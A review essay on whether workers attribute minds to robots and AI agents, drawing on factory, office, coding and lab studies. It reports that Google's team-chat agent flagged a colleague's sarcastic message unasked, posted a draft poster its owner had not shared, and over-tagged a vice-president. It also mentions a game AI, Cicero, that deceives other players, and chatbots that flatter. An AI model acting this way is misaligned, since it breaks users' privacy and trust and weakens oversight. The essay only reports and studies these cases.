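Sauppé and Mutlu studied three US factories that had each owned a robot called Baxter for four to eight months. Baxter has two arms and a screen that displays a pair of eyes, and it stands about as tall as a person when on its platform. At one factory it bagged medical cups, and at another it loaded plastic tubes into a machine. At the third, maintenance staff were teaching it to pack furniture hardware. Sauppé spent a total of seven days on site, and the pair interviewed six managers, eight maintenance workers and three operators. One operator at a time worked alongside the robot, monitored it and dealt with its common mistakes.

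The operators talked about Baxter as a "friend" or "work partner". One said her colleagues were amused by how much she liked working with it and called it her son. She sometimes wrote on her time sheet that "Baxter was not a team player today". An operator at another factory said the job felt like babysitting grandchildren when the robot broke down, and admitted to letting it know when it was annoying. Managers and maintenance staff mostly spoke of it as equipment, and called it "monotonous" and "error prone".

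The operator with the "son" came closest of anyone in these studies to saying that a robot had intentions. She understood that Baxter made mistakes, but after eight hours of them, she said, "that's when I think he knows what he's doing on purpose". It would beep, stop when she turned to look, and beep again once she had turned away. She may really have believed this for a moment at the end of a bad shift. If people do see a mind in a machine while using it and deny it afterwards, workers interviewed on the factory floor might be partway between belief and denial. She may also have been talking the way anyone does about a malfunctioning machine. The interviewer could have learned more by asking her whether Baxter had known that her back was turned.

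The contrast between operators and everyone else rests on only three operators, and more than half of their quoted remarks come from one woman. She and another of the three worked at the same factory, where someone had dressed the robot in a wig and a jester's hat, which probably made them less likely to think of it as plain equipment. Maintenance staff also sometimes talked about the robot as if it were a person. One said that the eyes "make him seem smart", and another wished that Baxter "could fix his own problems".

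Still, there are good reasons to expect a difference between the roles. Managers and maintenance staff had seen impressive demonstrations before Baxter arrived. They then found that it couldn't sense its surroundings quickly and reliably, so they had to fix everything around it in place. Sauppé and Mutlu think this disillusioned them, while the operators knew little about why the setup had changed. The split also fits Dennett's observation that people change stance with their job, since the maintenance staff had to repair Baxter and the operators had to anticipate its next move. The operators also had more at stake in each shift, because their own output fell when Baxter worked poorly.

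Thinking of Baxter this way may even have helped the operators supervise it. They often couldn't see the robot while doing their own work, so they learned to recognise faults by ear. The woman with the "son" compared it to a child: "if he's been quiet for too long, I know something's wrong". When she went to the toilet, she sometimes wanted somebody to watch it. If she did see a mind in Baxter, she saw one that needed supervision. A worker who thought of the same robot as a seasoned expert might have checked it less, so the kind of mind people attribute to a machine could matter as much as whether they attribute one.

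Employees said that Baxter's eyes made it seem intelligent and gave them confidence in what it would do, but the eyes were only pictures on a screen and the robot couldn't see with them. Sauppé and Mutlu warn that designers must keep a robot's perceived safety in line with its actual safety.

### Does it wear off?

Workers stop being surprised by robots. In Catholic Health Association's *Robots wheel their way into staff support roles at hospitals*, a Missouri hospital executive who helped oversee a trial of TUG said that visitors and patients still sometimes did a double take when one rolled past, but her co-workers had got used to them. People who are used to a robot can still call it by a name such as Kermit, though, and most of the field evidence suggests that affection grows with time. Carpenter found that soldiers were more likely to name a robot they had spent longer with, and her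 navy interviewee said that affection built up "as time goes by", as the robot did more of the work that could have killed him.

*Ripple Effects of an Embedded Social Agent* (Lee, Kiesler and colleagues, 2012) describes a robot snack-delivery service that ran in an office for four months, with each employee using it for two. As the robot's visits became routine, employees gave it social roles beyond delivery person. They were polite to it and protected it, and there was some jealousy. The novelty should have faded by the end of two months, but the social behaviour evidently hadn't disappeared, whatever the employees believed about the robot's mind.

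*Välkky's voyage on to a hospital ward* (Nettleton, Brown and colleagues, 2024) followed a trial of a care robot called Välkky on a neurological ward in Finland, where nurses steered it remotely with a virtual reality headset. The early excitement gave way to a more mixed experience as the trial went on. People can be disappointed with what a robot can do and still see a mind in it. There was also a real mind behind Välkky's movements throughout, because a nurse was controlling it.

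Time spent beside a robot and knowledge of how it works may have opposite effects on whether workers attribute a mind to it. The factory maintenance staff knew Baxter's workings best and were the least inclined to treat it as a companion. But the bomb-disposal operators also knew their robots' limits well, and Carpenter told Holland Michel that they still treated the robots like people or animals. Perhaps knowledge matters less when the robot also protects the worker's life. To find out whether mind attribution itself fades, researchers would need to ask the same workers the same questions when a robot arrives and again months later, and none of these studies appears to have done so.

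Recent field studies have mostly examined questions other than whether workers attribute minds to robots. Sergeeva, in *Robots in our Midst*, draws on ethnographies of robots in surgery, hospitality and elderly care to argue that robots subtly rearrange work instead of automating it. ChristianaCare's *Charting nurse led innovation* describes a three-year pilot, launched in 2022, in which a US health system used three robots across more than 80 inpatient units to see whether they could reduce nurses' nonclinical workload. *Robots as a Place for Socializing* (2022) examined both operators' dealings with factory robots and the social life around the machines. This newer work neither confirms nor overturns the older pattern, in which workers showed affection for robots and scolded them while saying they didn't believe the robots had minds.

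The older findings may also be a poor guide to newer robots. TUG spoke in stock announcements, and Baxter didn't speak at all. Baxter's operators wanted it to say good morning and "just shoot the breeze", which a robot running a current language model could do. If conversation leads people to see a mind in ChatGPT, as Colombatto suspects, a talking Baxter might have persuaded more than one operator that it was doing things on purpose.

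## What have field studies of chatbots and AI agents in offices found?

Office agents can say good morning, as Baxter's operators wished their robot could. People who share an agent disagree about what it is, and one person called it an apprentice in one answer and something close to Big Brother in another. Hardly anyone in the published interviews says that the agent thinks or feels. Nearly all of this evidence comes from interviews, focus groups and surveys in the technology industry, so it is better evidence of what people tell researchers about AI than of how they behave with it.

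### An agent in the team chat

The "has a feeling" episode comes from the most detailed of these studies. Qadri and colleagues don't name the company, but they all work for Google or Google DeepMind and say that the agent's developers belong to the same organisation. The agent, which they call Team Agent, had its own account, so a team could give it access to chats, documents and code as it would a new colleague. It could also act unprompted, such as by joining a discussion, reacting with an emoji or messaging someone privately. In five months the agent and its users produced more than 41,000 conversational turns, about a quarter of them the agent's.

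Some of the paper's authors built the agent. A separate group of researchers, who joined after it was already in use, chose the interviewees, ran the interviews and analysed them. The developers saw only the findings and anonymised quotations, and reviewed the finished paper. They probably didn't tone it down much, since it is full of complaints about their product. But the interviewees were talking to one colleague about another's work, and some may have been more polite than they would have been to an outsider.

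The team that spoke of the agent's "soul" had chosen its name and pronouns when setting it up. The member who told the interviewers about this preferred its friendly manner to a "beep boop type thing", and trusted it more because it seemed to understand the team, but also called it a "black box". When the agent agreed to respond less often, the user complained, "I have no idea where that updated in her memory." The user called the agent "her" while taking what Dennett called the design stance, wanting to know where the software stored a setting. Since the team had configured the agent's soul themselves, they may have thought of it as more like a mascot's than a person's.

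The user who concluded that the agent "has a feeling" had seen the exchange only in the lead's screenshot. The same user said the agent "acted very nicely" when it asked two people who were monopolising a 1,500-person channel to move to a side thread. This user evidently valued Team Agent for moderating politely, which makes it more likely that the remark about feeling was partly a compliment. Even so, no other quoted user came as close to attributing conscious experience to the agent.

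Users who wanted a plain tool mostly objected to how the agent behaved. One had never imagined that "it was going to try to be my friend". Another disliked its emojis and jokes, and thought that companion-like software would be "bad for society". A third didn't want it to "be excited for me or praise me". Some attributed its praise to language models' tendency to flatter. A person could hold any of these opinions without a settled view on whether the agent has a mind, and might even want an impersonal tool because they find a friendly one too easy to treat as a person. The user who called its sociability "a veneer" explained that the agent "can't reject you", but this concerns what is at stake in a relationship and could be true even of an agent that had thoughts.

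Other users placed the agent at the bottom of the hierarchy, as a "talkative intern", a "failing apprentice" or a new hire. One compared it to a puppy, cute but not yet something you trust. These comparisons describe the agent's role. The users seem to have chosen "intern" because interns are junior and need supervision, not because interns have minds. One user noticed, though, that colleagues would take time to explain things to a junior person but expected the agent to "bring value".

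People also changed their comparisons within a single interview. The user who called the agent a failing apprentice also said that it felt like "big brother", and the member of the "soul" team likened it to an intern taking orders from nine people. Each comparison fitted what the agent had just done in the story. If a survey had made these people choose between "tool" and "teammate", their answers might have depended on which episode they remembered first.

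### Feeling watched

The developers designed Team Agent to coach people on how they communicated. In one team, it treated a sarcastic joke as serious and privately flagged its language and mood, which "freaked" out a colleague. Another user felt the "need to be super positive all the time" to avoid being flagged. Some people moved sensitive conversations, such as those about hiring, to chats without the agent. One user suspected that their team now used the main chat less, but the researchers didn't measure this.

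Qadri and colleagues point out that Team Agent gathered and stored data in much the same way as the company's email and chat systems, but it also took part in the conversation. People rarely feel judged by an email archive, so workers' unease about the agent could mean that they attributed agency to it, though none of them said so. A worker might insist that the agent is just a tool and still write more carefully when it is in the chat.

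But the users also had practical reasons to be wary, even if they were sure that the agent had no mind. It did comment on people's tone, and it once posted a link to a draft poster that the poster's owner didn't want anyone to see yet.

*It Felt a Bit Eerie*, a laboratory study by Yin, Chiang and colleagues (2026), found a similar reaction without any coaching. In the study, 48 people wrote with an AI editor. One version of the editor moved a cursor around the page and typed its suggestions one character at a time. The cursor helped people understand what the editor intended, but it also made them feel watched.

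The agent also changed how colleagues helped one another. One user described a "bystander effect" in which people no longer answered requests for help in the chat because "they assume someone is handling it", when only the agent had replied. These colleagues may not have thought the agent understood the problem, since any thread with a reply can look at a glance as though someone has dealt with it. The researchers recommend distinct visual markers for what an AI agent does in a chat, which might prevent some of these mistakes.

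### Earning autonomy

Team Agent had most of its capabilities enabled from the start, and several users thought it should have had to earn them. "It hasn't earned its space, it has asserted its space", said one. Another compared it with a junior employee, who gets easy tasks first and more freedom after doing them well. Some teams chose to try the agent in limited settings first. One kept it inside its own chat, where mistakes were easy to correct, and another used it only in what a member called a "walled garden". When users lost trust in the agent, it became either useless or a burden. One learned "not to trust it" and began to ignore it, while another had to "watch its every action".

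Qadri and colleagues recommend that agents start with tight limits and gain autonomy gradually as they prove themselves. This is sensible, but one of their interviewees pointed out a problem with comparing an agent to a junior employee. The agent was excellent at some things and terrible at others, and "these two extremes don't usually happen in humans". It could find a bug in a way that another user thought no human would have tried, yet it also tagged a vice-president in 16 separate bug reports. When a new hire does easy tasks well, a manager can usually infer that the person is ready for harder ones. That inference is much weaker for an agent like this, so the comparison can mislead even a manager who is certain that the agent has no mind. A team would need to keep a separate record for each kind of task, and probably start new records whenever the developers changed the underlying model.

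Programmers describe what they want from an agent in more mechanical terms. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Before giving agents more autonomy, the developers needed them to be reliable, as people want a new colleague to be, and also bounded, observable and reversible.

The difference may come from the work itself. Programmers have long had tools for undoing changes to code, but a chat message can't be taken back once someone has read it. Qadri and colleagues also found that people had no easy way to isolate and undo the agent's edits in the company's shared documents. When an agent's actions are hard to undo, its users have to trust it more, and they may describe that trust in the words they use for trusting people.

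### Programmers who "collaborate" with AI

In *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt studied the writing of four well-known engineers who adopted coding agents early, then surveyed a wider group of developers. In 2025 the four engineers used agents only in supporting roles, such as drafting specifications or suggesting alternatives, and decided on the architecture themselves. By 2026 developers were involving agents in much more of the work, but humans were still accountable.

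Ververs and colleagues also asked what developers understood by "collaboration" with an agent. Most described a division of labour, with some steps for the human, some for the agent and some for both. A developer could divide work this way while thinking of the agent as an elaborate compiler. The researchers use human terms for coding agents because they find it practical, and add that "no philosophical position is implied". Many developers who talk about collaborating with an agent may likewise not be implying that it has a mind.

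A senior developer interviewed in Czech for *Human-AI Programming Role Optimization* (2025) said they knew that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, doesn't really "think" about their code. But they caught themselves explaining things to it "as if it needs to understand my reasoning". The paper presents this as a developer having to hold two contradictory mental models of the AI at once.

The two models can coexist, as they did for Dennett's chess player. Explaining the reasons for a request also often gets a better result, because a language model's output depends on the text it receives. The developer's habit would be stronger evidence that they attribute a mind to Claude if it persisted when it did no good, for example if they kept justifying a decision to Claude after the work was finished.

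Two other workplace studies address different questions. For *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), researchers interviewed 22 people at Microsoft and surveyed 1,534 about the qualities they value in human co-workers and in AI. A worker could value the same quality in both and still believe that only the human has a mind. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) uses interviews to examine who makes decisions at work and who has to answer for them.

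### What tech workers mean by "humanlike"

Tech workers who call AI humanlike often mean something that has little to do with minds. For *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI*, Díaz, Shelby and colleagues (2025) held seven focus groups of about two hours each with 30 US workers, including engineers, product managers, writers and policy analysts. The paper appeared in December 2025, but the sessions took place in October and November 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old. The workers mostly talked about chatbots that answered when someone typed a question, and no group discussed an agent like Google's, which could join in uninvited.

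Many of the workers were struck by how the chatbots responded. A content manager liked being able to go back and forth with one as with another person, changing a text in small steps. Others mentioned that chatbots adapted to a user's tone and apologised for wrong answers. One worker found ChatGPT "hilarious". Errors could also make a chatbot seem human. It made the same comma mistakes that people commonly make, which the content manager said "almost makes it more human". Several of these cues may already have changed. Díaz and colleagues note that some developers have deliberately stopped their chatbots from apologising, and newer models probably make fewer comma mistakes.

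Workers also used "humanlike" to describe things that nobody would think had a mind. A policy analyst used it for fake identity documents that fraudsters had made with AI. She meant that the documents could pass for genuine ones, and she left her job because there were so many convincing fakes that the company couldn't keep up. A survey question about whether AI is "humanlike" would not distinguish her answer from that of someone who thinks ChatGPT has emotions.

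Only one of the quoted workers came close to attributing conscious experience to AI. A woman in communications at a medical technology company said that it seemed to have an idea of right and wrong "and to really experience it", but in the same sentence she said that AI "mimics" emotion. She may have been describing how it comes across or been unsure herself. The workers did not openly discuss whether they were attributing intentions, emotions, free will or consciousness to AI, so the researchers had prepared labels for remarks that implied it. The researchers had also opened each session by talking about humanlike qualities in nonhuman things, which may have encouraged people to look for them.

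The workers worried more about accuracy. The content manager said that a chatbot's fluent, humanlike answers make errors harder to notice, and "if you're not careful you just run with it". A chatbot had once suggested an article for the company's blog on how to clean a microwave's filter, which sounds reasonable, but the manager said those filters can't be cleaned. An engineer described an AI-generated Linux command that would have been "horribly dangerous" to run, and thought AI's human manner was misleading.

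This is a worry about overreliance, and it doesn't depend on anyone attributing a mind to the chatbot, since people also trust a well-written manual more than a badly written one. The same content manager noticed the harmless comma mistakes, which made the chatbot seem more human, and warned that good prose can hide factual errors. Someone who judged an answer by its polish would catch the comma mistakes but might miss the filter. The focus groups recorded these worries but did not measure how many errors the workers missed.

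### Five weeks with the same AI teammate

Four of the 17 users in the Google study had worked with Team Agent for five months, and another four for a week. Qadri and colleagues don't link these durations to the users' opinions, so their study can't show whether people saw more or less of a mind in the agent as they spent more time with it.

*Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) followed the same people over time, but its participants were students. In an education course at a US university, 17 teams worked with an AI teammate called Alex Ivy in weekly chat sessions of about ten minutes. The researchers randomly assigned nine teams a version that challenged quick agreement and eight a supportive version that invited quiet members to speak and acknowledged contributions others had overlooked. In both versions, the agent itself determined when to join in. The main analysis covers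 48 students and excludes the third session because of a technical fault.

The students' responses changed at different speeds:

| What the researchers measured | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|
| Social language in replies to the agent | More towards the supportive version from the first session, with no growth afterwards |
| How helpful students found the agent | Rose and fell with how much it wrote that week; lower for the supportive version every time |
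| How well students thought their team worked together | Supportive-version teams started lower and finished higher |

The immediate difference in social language fits Nass and Reeves's work on social responses to computers, but it was only marginally significant (p = 0.095) and may be due to chance. The students' replies to Alex Ivy also contained less agreement, less social language and fewer exclamation marks than their replies to human teammates.

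The helpfulness ratings may be more useful to employers. Students' trust in AI before the course predicted neither their first ratings nor how the ratings changed. The agent's behavior in a given week mattered more, which suggests that people will revise their opinion of an AI colleague quite readily. But students gave higher ratings when the agent wrote more, and longer contributions aren't necessarily better, so a firm that relied on such ratings could end up favoring an agent that writes a lot.

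Students with the supportive agent used words such as "teammate" more often in their spoken reflections, though they found it less helpful, and some called it an "annoying cheerleader" or a "yes-man". Nixon and colleagues warn that word counts don't show whether students accepted the agent as a teammate. The agent's job may also have affected the count, since it kept drawing in quiet teammates, which is hard to describe without using the word. Still, the result gives companies reason to doubt that the word is a sign of success.

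The teams that rated the agent least helpful reported the most improvement in how well they worked together. The supportive agent may have gradually helped them work together, or the students may have bonded over how annoying it was. With 17 teams, the researchers can't distinguish between these explanations.

Nobody asked the students whether Alex Ivy had thoughts or feelings. They might have formed a belief about its mind at once, as they did their way of talking to it, or revised that belief from week to week in response to its behaviour, as they did their ratings. The students also differed from employees in ways that could matter. In the sessions the researchers analysed, they spent less than an hour in total with the agent, and it didn't remember individual students from one week to the next. It couldn't take their jobs or pass on their drafts, and no manager was relying on their work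 with it. An office worker who has spent months with an agent that remembers past conversations has had far more opportunity to grow attached to it or tired of it.

### The engineer who believed it

In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, concluded that LaMDA, a chatbot he was testing, was sentient. Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient'* (2022) reports that his task was to find out whether LaMDA showed prejudice, for example against certain religions. He exchanged thousands of messages with it, according to a CNN report carried by ABC7. In an internal memo, *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, he and a collaborator wrote that they couldn't answer the question definitively but that people should take it seriously.

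Tiku (2022) broke the story in the Washington Post, in *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life*, and Lemoine's claim became international news. He went further in public, comparing LaMDA to a "kid that happened to know physics", according to Prater (2022) in *Google employee reportedly put on leave after claiming chatbot became sentient*. Google put him on leave and dismissed him in July, saying that he had broken its employment and data security policies and that his claims were "wholly unfounded".

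This is much better evidence of belief than anything in the interviews, because it meets both of Peters's criteria. Lemoine risked his job over his claim and stood by it when his employer told him he was wrong. The Google team that gave its agent a "soul" four years later used a similar word, but nothing in the study suggests that anyone on the team would have done the same.

Lemoine's case shows that someone who understands the technology can still come to believe that it has a mind. He was a senior software engineer and, according to Axios' *Chatbot AI has a mind of its own, Google engineer claims* (2022), worked in Google's Responsible AI group. *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'* (Kahn, 2022) found that AI researchers agreed he was wrong. Most people with similar knowledge evidently disagreed with him, so technical knowledge may still make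 a difference.

The case also cannot show what caused Lemoine's belief. He pointed to LaMDA's replies, saying that it had been "incredibly consistent" about what it wanted and what rights it believed it had (Cabral, 2022, *Google fires software engineer Blake Lemoine*). A being with settled wishes would be consistent, but a system that had learned from human writing how such a being talks might be too. Long conversations may have persuaded him, as Colombatto's account of ChatGPT users would predict. He may also have started out more open to the idea than his colleagues, and asked LaMDA questions that they would not have thought to ask. To separate these explanations, researchers would have needed to know what he believed before he started and what other testers believed after a similar number of messages.

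The case is even less useful for judging how common such beliefs are. The public heard about Lemoine because he published his conversations and lost his job. An engineer who reached the same conclusion but told nobody would not have made the news, and might well have kept quiet in a focus group too.

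## Which design features make a tool seem to have a mind?

People see more of a mind in an AI system when it expresses emotions, reflects on itself or seems to choose its own goals, and when someone introduces it as a companion. Emotional features usually raise ratings of both agency and conscious experience, while signs of analytical skill raise only the agency ratings. Researchers know much less about the effects of memory and expressions of doubt. Describing AI more plainly has so far done little to reduce how much of a mind people see in it.

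Almost all of these findings come from online volunteers, who typically read a paragraph or watched a short video and then rated a system they would never work with. Such experiments can show that a feature changes people's judgements, but not how much it would sway an accountant who has used the same AI agent for months and heard colleagues complain about it. The evidence from workers comes mostly from interviews. In some, factory staff said that the Baxter robot's eyes made it seem intelligent, but nobody tested this by covering the eyes on some of the robots.

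### Introducing AI as a companion

A few minutes of video can change how much of a mind people attribute to AI. For *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025) recruited 470 US adults without expertise in computing through Prolific and randomly assigned them to watch one of three videos or none. One video explained how large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, predict the next word. Another suggested tasks to use them for. The third presented them as companions and described talking to one as "like talking to a close friend who truly cares about you", according to an earlier report on the same experiment, Chen, Kim and colleagues' *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions*.

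Everyone then rated how capable LLMs are of 40 things, from 1 ("not at all capable") to 7 ("highly capable"):

| Kind of capacity | Companion video | Other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, such as reasoning and remembering | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised the first two ratings by about half a point each. Some viewers may simply have repeated what they heard in the video, but the effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities it mentioned. The "emotional" row covers more than conscious experience, because Chen and colleagues grouped capacities whose ratings rose and fell together, which put having thoughts, intentions and free will in the emotional group. The video therefore seems to have raised ratings of both agency and experience, but the table doesn't show how much it raised each.

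The researchers repeated the experiment with 604 new participants in August 2025, nine months later, and the companion video had much the same effect. This time the participants also answered factual questions with help from a fictitious LLM called Theta. Those who watched the companion video gave the same answer as Theta 77% of the time, against 74% to 76% in the other groups, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the first experiment, people who watched the companion video said they trusted LLMs' output less than those who watched the video about useful tasks (4.31 against 4.77 out of 7). So a company could lead people to see more of a mind in its software without making them trust or follow it more, at least on trivia questions with nothing at stake.

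### Emotional and first-person language

Kang, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI*, studied which features of text make a chatbot seem conscious. They took 99 passages from conversations with Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, and three of the researchers scored each passage on eight features, such as fluency, empathy and logical reasoning. Then 123 South Korean adults, who knew an AI had written the passages, rated how conscious the AI seemed in each one. The researchers analysed each person's ratings separately, and the eight features predicted the ratings better than chance for 82 of the 123 people.

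Two features stood out as making the AI seem more conscious. Self-reflection, in which the AI treats itself as a distinct being and examines its own inner states, predicted the ratings of 39 people. Expressing emotions of its own predicted the ratings of 35. Displays of knowledge mostly had the opposite effect, also for 39 people.

These results concern conscious experience and offer little evidence about agency. They also come from comparing ready-made passages that differed in many ways. A passage in which Claude described a feeling may also have discussed whether it could have feelings, and that discussion, rather than the emotion, could have swayed readers. Responses also varied widely. Kang and colleagues sorted people into seven groups, including one swayed mainly by unexpected ideas and another for whom fluent language made the AI seem less conscious. If workers vary as much, the same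 chatbot could seem conscious to one member of a team but not to another.

Kim and McGill's experiments give better evidence that emotional features cause people to see a mind. For one of the experiments in *AI-induced dehumanization*, Kim and McGill (2024) had 651 Prolific participants read about one of three fictitious medical programs, then rate its mind on a seven-point scale:

| Program | Agency | Conscious experience |
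|---|---|---|
| Virtual therapist that responds to subtle emotions | 4.05 | 2.13 |
| Diagnostic program that analyses scans and transcripts | 3.81 | 1.55 |
| Program that summarises survey answers | 3.36 | 1.44 |

The therapist scored higher than the survey program on both agency (d = 0.48) and experience (d = 0.58). The statistic d is the difference between two averages in standard deviations, and researchers usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The diagnostic program scored higher than the survey program only on agency (d = 0.32). Kim and McGill had expected emotional abilities to raise both scores, because people find it hard to imagine emotion without thought, though they can easily imagine thought without emotion. But the therapist's experience score was near the bottom of the scale, so most participants evidently still doubted that it could feel.

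The three programs did different jobs, which could explain some of the gap. In a supplementary study, Kim and McGill avoided this problem by describing one smart mirror for home workouts in two ways. One description emphasised the personal messages it sent to encourage people, and the other emphasised its measurements of their posture. People saw considerably more of a mind in the encouraging mirror (d = 0.91). An office agent that congratulates staff on clearing a backlog might have a similar effect, although people may react differently to receiving a message than to a description of one.

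None of these experiments isolates the word "I". Removing it would take a developer a lot of rewriting, because chatbots use it even when they deny being human. In *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI*, Karami, Lutz and colleagues (2026) sorted ChatGPT's output into 17 humanlike behaviours, and one of their examples of self-awareness begins "I don't have a personal name like a human". They did not measure how users react to these behaviours.

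Karami and colleagues found that asking a chatbot directly about its inner states often produced a disclaimer, so they also wrote indirect questions, such as which kinds of problem it finds most engaging. A worker could easily ask something like that in passing, so a firm that tests its chatbot only by asking whether it has feelings could miss emotional language that its staff will see.

### Voice, face and movement

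A voice alone may not do much to make a tool seem to have a mind. In Ladak and colleagues' survey of 26 entities, Siri and Alexa, which respond to spoken commands, scored about the same as ChatGPT on experience. But this is a weak test, because participants saw only a picture and a two-sentence description of each system and never heard it speak. A better experiment would have people complete the same task with the same chatbot, some by voice and others by text.

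A lifelike body seems to raise perceived experience more than perceived agency. Of the 14 AI systems in the survey, a robotic puppy called Jennie scored highest on experience (17 out of 100) and lowest on agency (22). The next highest on experience were a humanoid robot called Sophia and Replika, a companion chatbot with a virtual human body. People still thought Jennie had less capacity for pain and pleasure than an ant.

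Tombot designed its robot puppy, Jennie, to comfort people, and that purpose may do as much as its body to make it seem to have a mind. Pauketat and colleagues cite earlier research in which people attributed more emotion, but no more capacity for thought, to robots with a social purpose than to robots with an economic one. Replika and Sophia also exist mainly to interact with people. An invoice-matching agent with a puppy's face might seem to feel less than Jennie does, because its purpose is economic.

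The effect of a human face is less clear. Ladak and colleagues cite a study in which people saw more capacity for language and thought in more humanlike robots, which would mean they saw more agency in them. But *AI and Consciousness* (2026) suggests that people may connect more easily with a chatbot that has no face or body. A text-only chatbot avoids the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel when something looks almost human. An avatar could therefore make office software seem both more intelligent and more off-putting.

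A robot can seem to have a mind without having a face. Kim and McGill showed 195 people a video of Atlas, a two-legged robot, either dancing to music or doing parkour. Everyone read the same description of the robot's purpose. Those who saw it dance rated it higher on both agency (d = 0.48) and experience (d = 0.34). The robot was identical in both videos, so its looks can't explain the difference, but the videos may have differed in other ways, such as the music.

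Office software can move things on a screen, and this movement may suggest an agent behind it. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, a cursor that typed suggestions by itself made writers feel watched.

### Acting unprompted and choosing goals

Describing a system as autonomous clearly makes people attribute more agency to it, but the evidence is mixed on whether it also makes them attribute more feeling.

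Pauketat and colleagues had participants read about Corion, a fictional assistant that does calculations, finds information and writes summaries. Some read that Corion could turn itself on at any time and act completely independently. In one example, a cool breeze led it to switch itself on, abandon its calculations and read about wind instead. Others read that Corion could never turn itself on and had stayed off until someone needed a calculation.

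Among the 254 people in the first experiment, those who read about the autonomous version gave Corion much higher scores on a scale that mixes thinking and feeling (d = 1.47). They also rated its capacity to sense and feel about 30 points higher out of 100 (d = 1.30), although the description was about its independence. A second experiment, with 256 people, varied whether Corion could feel. The version that could feel scored even higher on the mixed scale (d = 2.14), and people also thought it was more autonomous (d = 1.64).

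In two larger experiments, with 741 and 1,451 people, the researchers told all participants both whether Corion was autonomous and whether it could feel. Autonomy then accounted for only about 2% of the remaining variation in how much people thought Corion could feel, compared with roughly 30% in the first experiment. People seem to infer feelings from autonomy mainly when nobody has told them whether the system can feel. If this holds at work, a firm introducing an agent that acts unprompted could reduce such guesses by saying whether it believes the agent has feelings.

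A real design change would probably have a much smaller effect than these figures suggest. The researchers described Corion as either completely independent or not independent at all, while most agents fall somewhere in between. They included no neutral description to show which version had changed people's responses. An agent that posts a reminder every Friday acts unprompted but hasn't chosen a goal, and these experiments can't separate the effects of those two traits. In each of the four experiments, at most 24% of participants worked with AI.

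More realistic descriptions produced a smaller difference. Participants in a study by Ladak and colleagues attributed slightly more agency to AgentGPT, a program that breaks a goal into subtasks and carries them out, than to ChatGPT, but no more experience. Pauketat and colleagues also cite research in which people who saw a system as more autonomous saw it as less capable of pain and pleasure. This fits a common idea of machines as capable but cold, which may describe invoice software better than Corion does.

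In the workplace, these features often appear together. One message from Qadri and colleagues' office agent called the agent a team member, said what it would "appreciate", and probably came unexpectedly. It led one user to say that the agent "has a feeling", but the user could have been responding to any of these features. The developers could have tested which one mattered by having the agent send similar messages without the emotional wording, or only when someone asked for its view.

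### Reasoning, doubt and memory

A reputation for good analysis seems to lead people to attribute more agency to a tool, but not more experience. Kim and McGill found this pattern with a diagnostic program, and Ladak and colleagues' survey found it with game-playing systems. Cicero, which negotiates with and deceives other players in the board game Diplomacy, scored highest of the survey's 14 AI systems on agency (39 out of 100), but well below the robotic puppy on experience. In Kang and colleagues' study, logical reasoning was not among the main features that made the AI seem conscious.

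Many chatbots now also print their reasoning as they work, which could have a different effect. One example from Karami and colleagues is "Alright, I need to approach this with care". The sentence introduces a step in a task, but it also sounds like someone with a motive. A numbered list of the same steps might help a worker check the answer equally well without giving that impression.

The effect of doubt probably depends on what the chatbot is unsure about. "I'm not sure whether I enjoy this" is the sort of self-reflection that made Claude seem conscious to many of Kang and colleagues' participants. Their study gives little reason to expect the same effect from "I'm not sure this invoice matches," which is about the invoice. Firms that want staff to catch errors have good reason to keep expressions of doubt about the work. To lower the chance that the chatbot seems conscious, they could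 have it write "this match is uncertain" instead, though the two wordings would need to be compared to see whether the change makes any difference.

None of these experiments varied memory across conversations, which may be the biggest gap in this research. Gray, Gray and Wegner counted memory as part of agency, and people already credit LLMs with a lot of it. In August 2025, Chen and colleagues' participants rated LLMs an average of 5.2 out of 7 on five thinking capacities, including remembering. A chatbot that recalls last month's budget may therefore not seem much more capable of thought than one that doesn't. One that asks about a worker's sick mother a week later might have more effect on perceived experience, because people show they care partly by remembering such things. An employer could test this by switching off long-term memory for half of its teams, although those teams would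 also have a less useful tool.

### Seeing a demonstration and using the tool

Even a brief look at what a chatbot can do makes people see more of a mind in it. In the preprint *Brief exposure increases mind perception to ChatGPT* (2023), participants saw just three prompts with ChatGPT's replies, and their ratings of its agency and experience both rose, according to Ladak and colleagues.

*Attributing Mind to Large Language Models* (Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone, 2026) extended the work to other models, including Claude and Meta's LLaMA. A column about its four experiments, *When Chatbots Can Start to Seem Like They Have Minds* (republished by QOSHE, 2026), reports that exposure raised perceived agency and, in some cases, perceived experience. The column gives no effect sizes, so it doesn't show whether the change was large enough to matter at work.

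Reading examples of a chatbot's replies sometimes did more to make people see a mind in it than chatting with it did. The researchers think this is because many people used the chatbot like a search engine, asking plain factual questions, while the examples showed more humour and creativity. This agrees with Kang and colleagues' finding that displays of knowledge make an AI seem less conscious. It also suggests that staff could see more of a mind in a new tool after a launch event with carefully chosen highlights than after a week of using it to look up expense rules.

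Chen and colleagues have some evidence that dull or disappointing use can lower perceived agency. Among people who had watched the companion video, those who answered eight factual questions with help from a chatbot, Theta, before rating LLMs gave lower scores for thinking than those who rated LLMs first (5.41 against 5.83). The same was true among people who had watched the video about useful tasks (4.79 against 5.33). Ratings of emotional capacities didn't change. But the researchers had written Theta's answers so that half were wrong and half contradicted themselves, and a reliable chatbot might not have lowered the scores for thinking at all.

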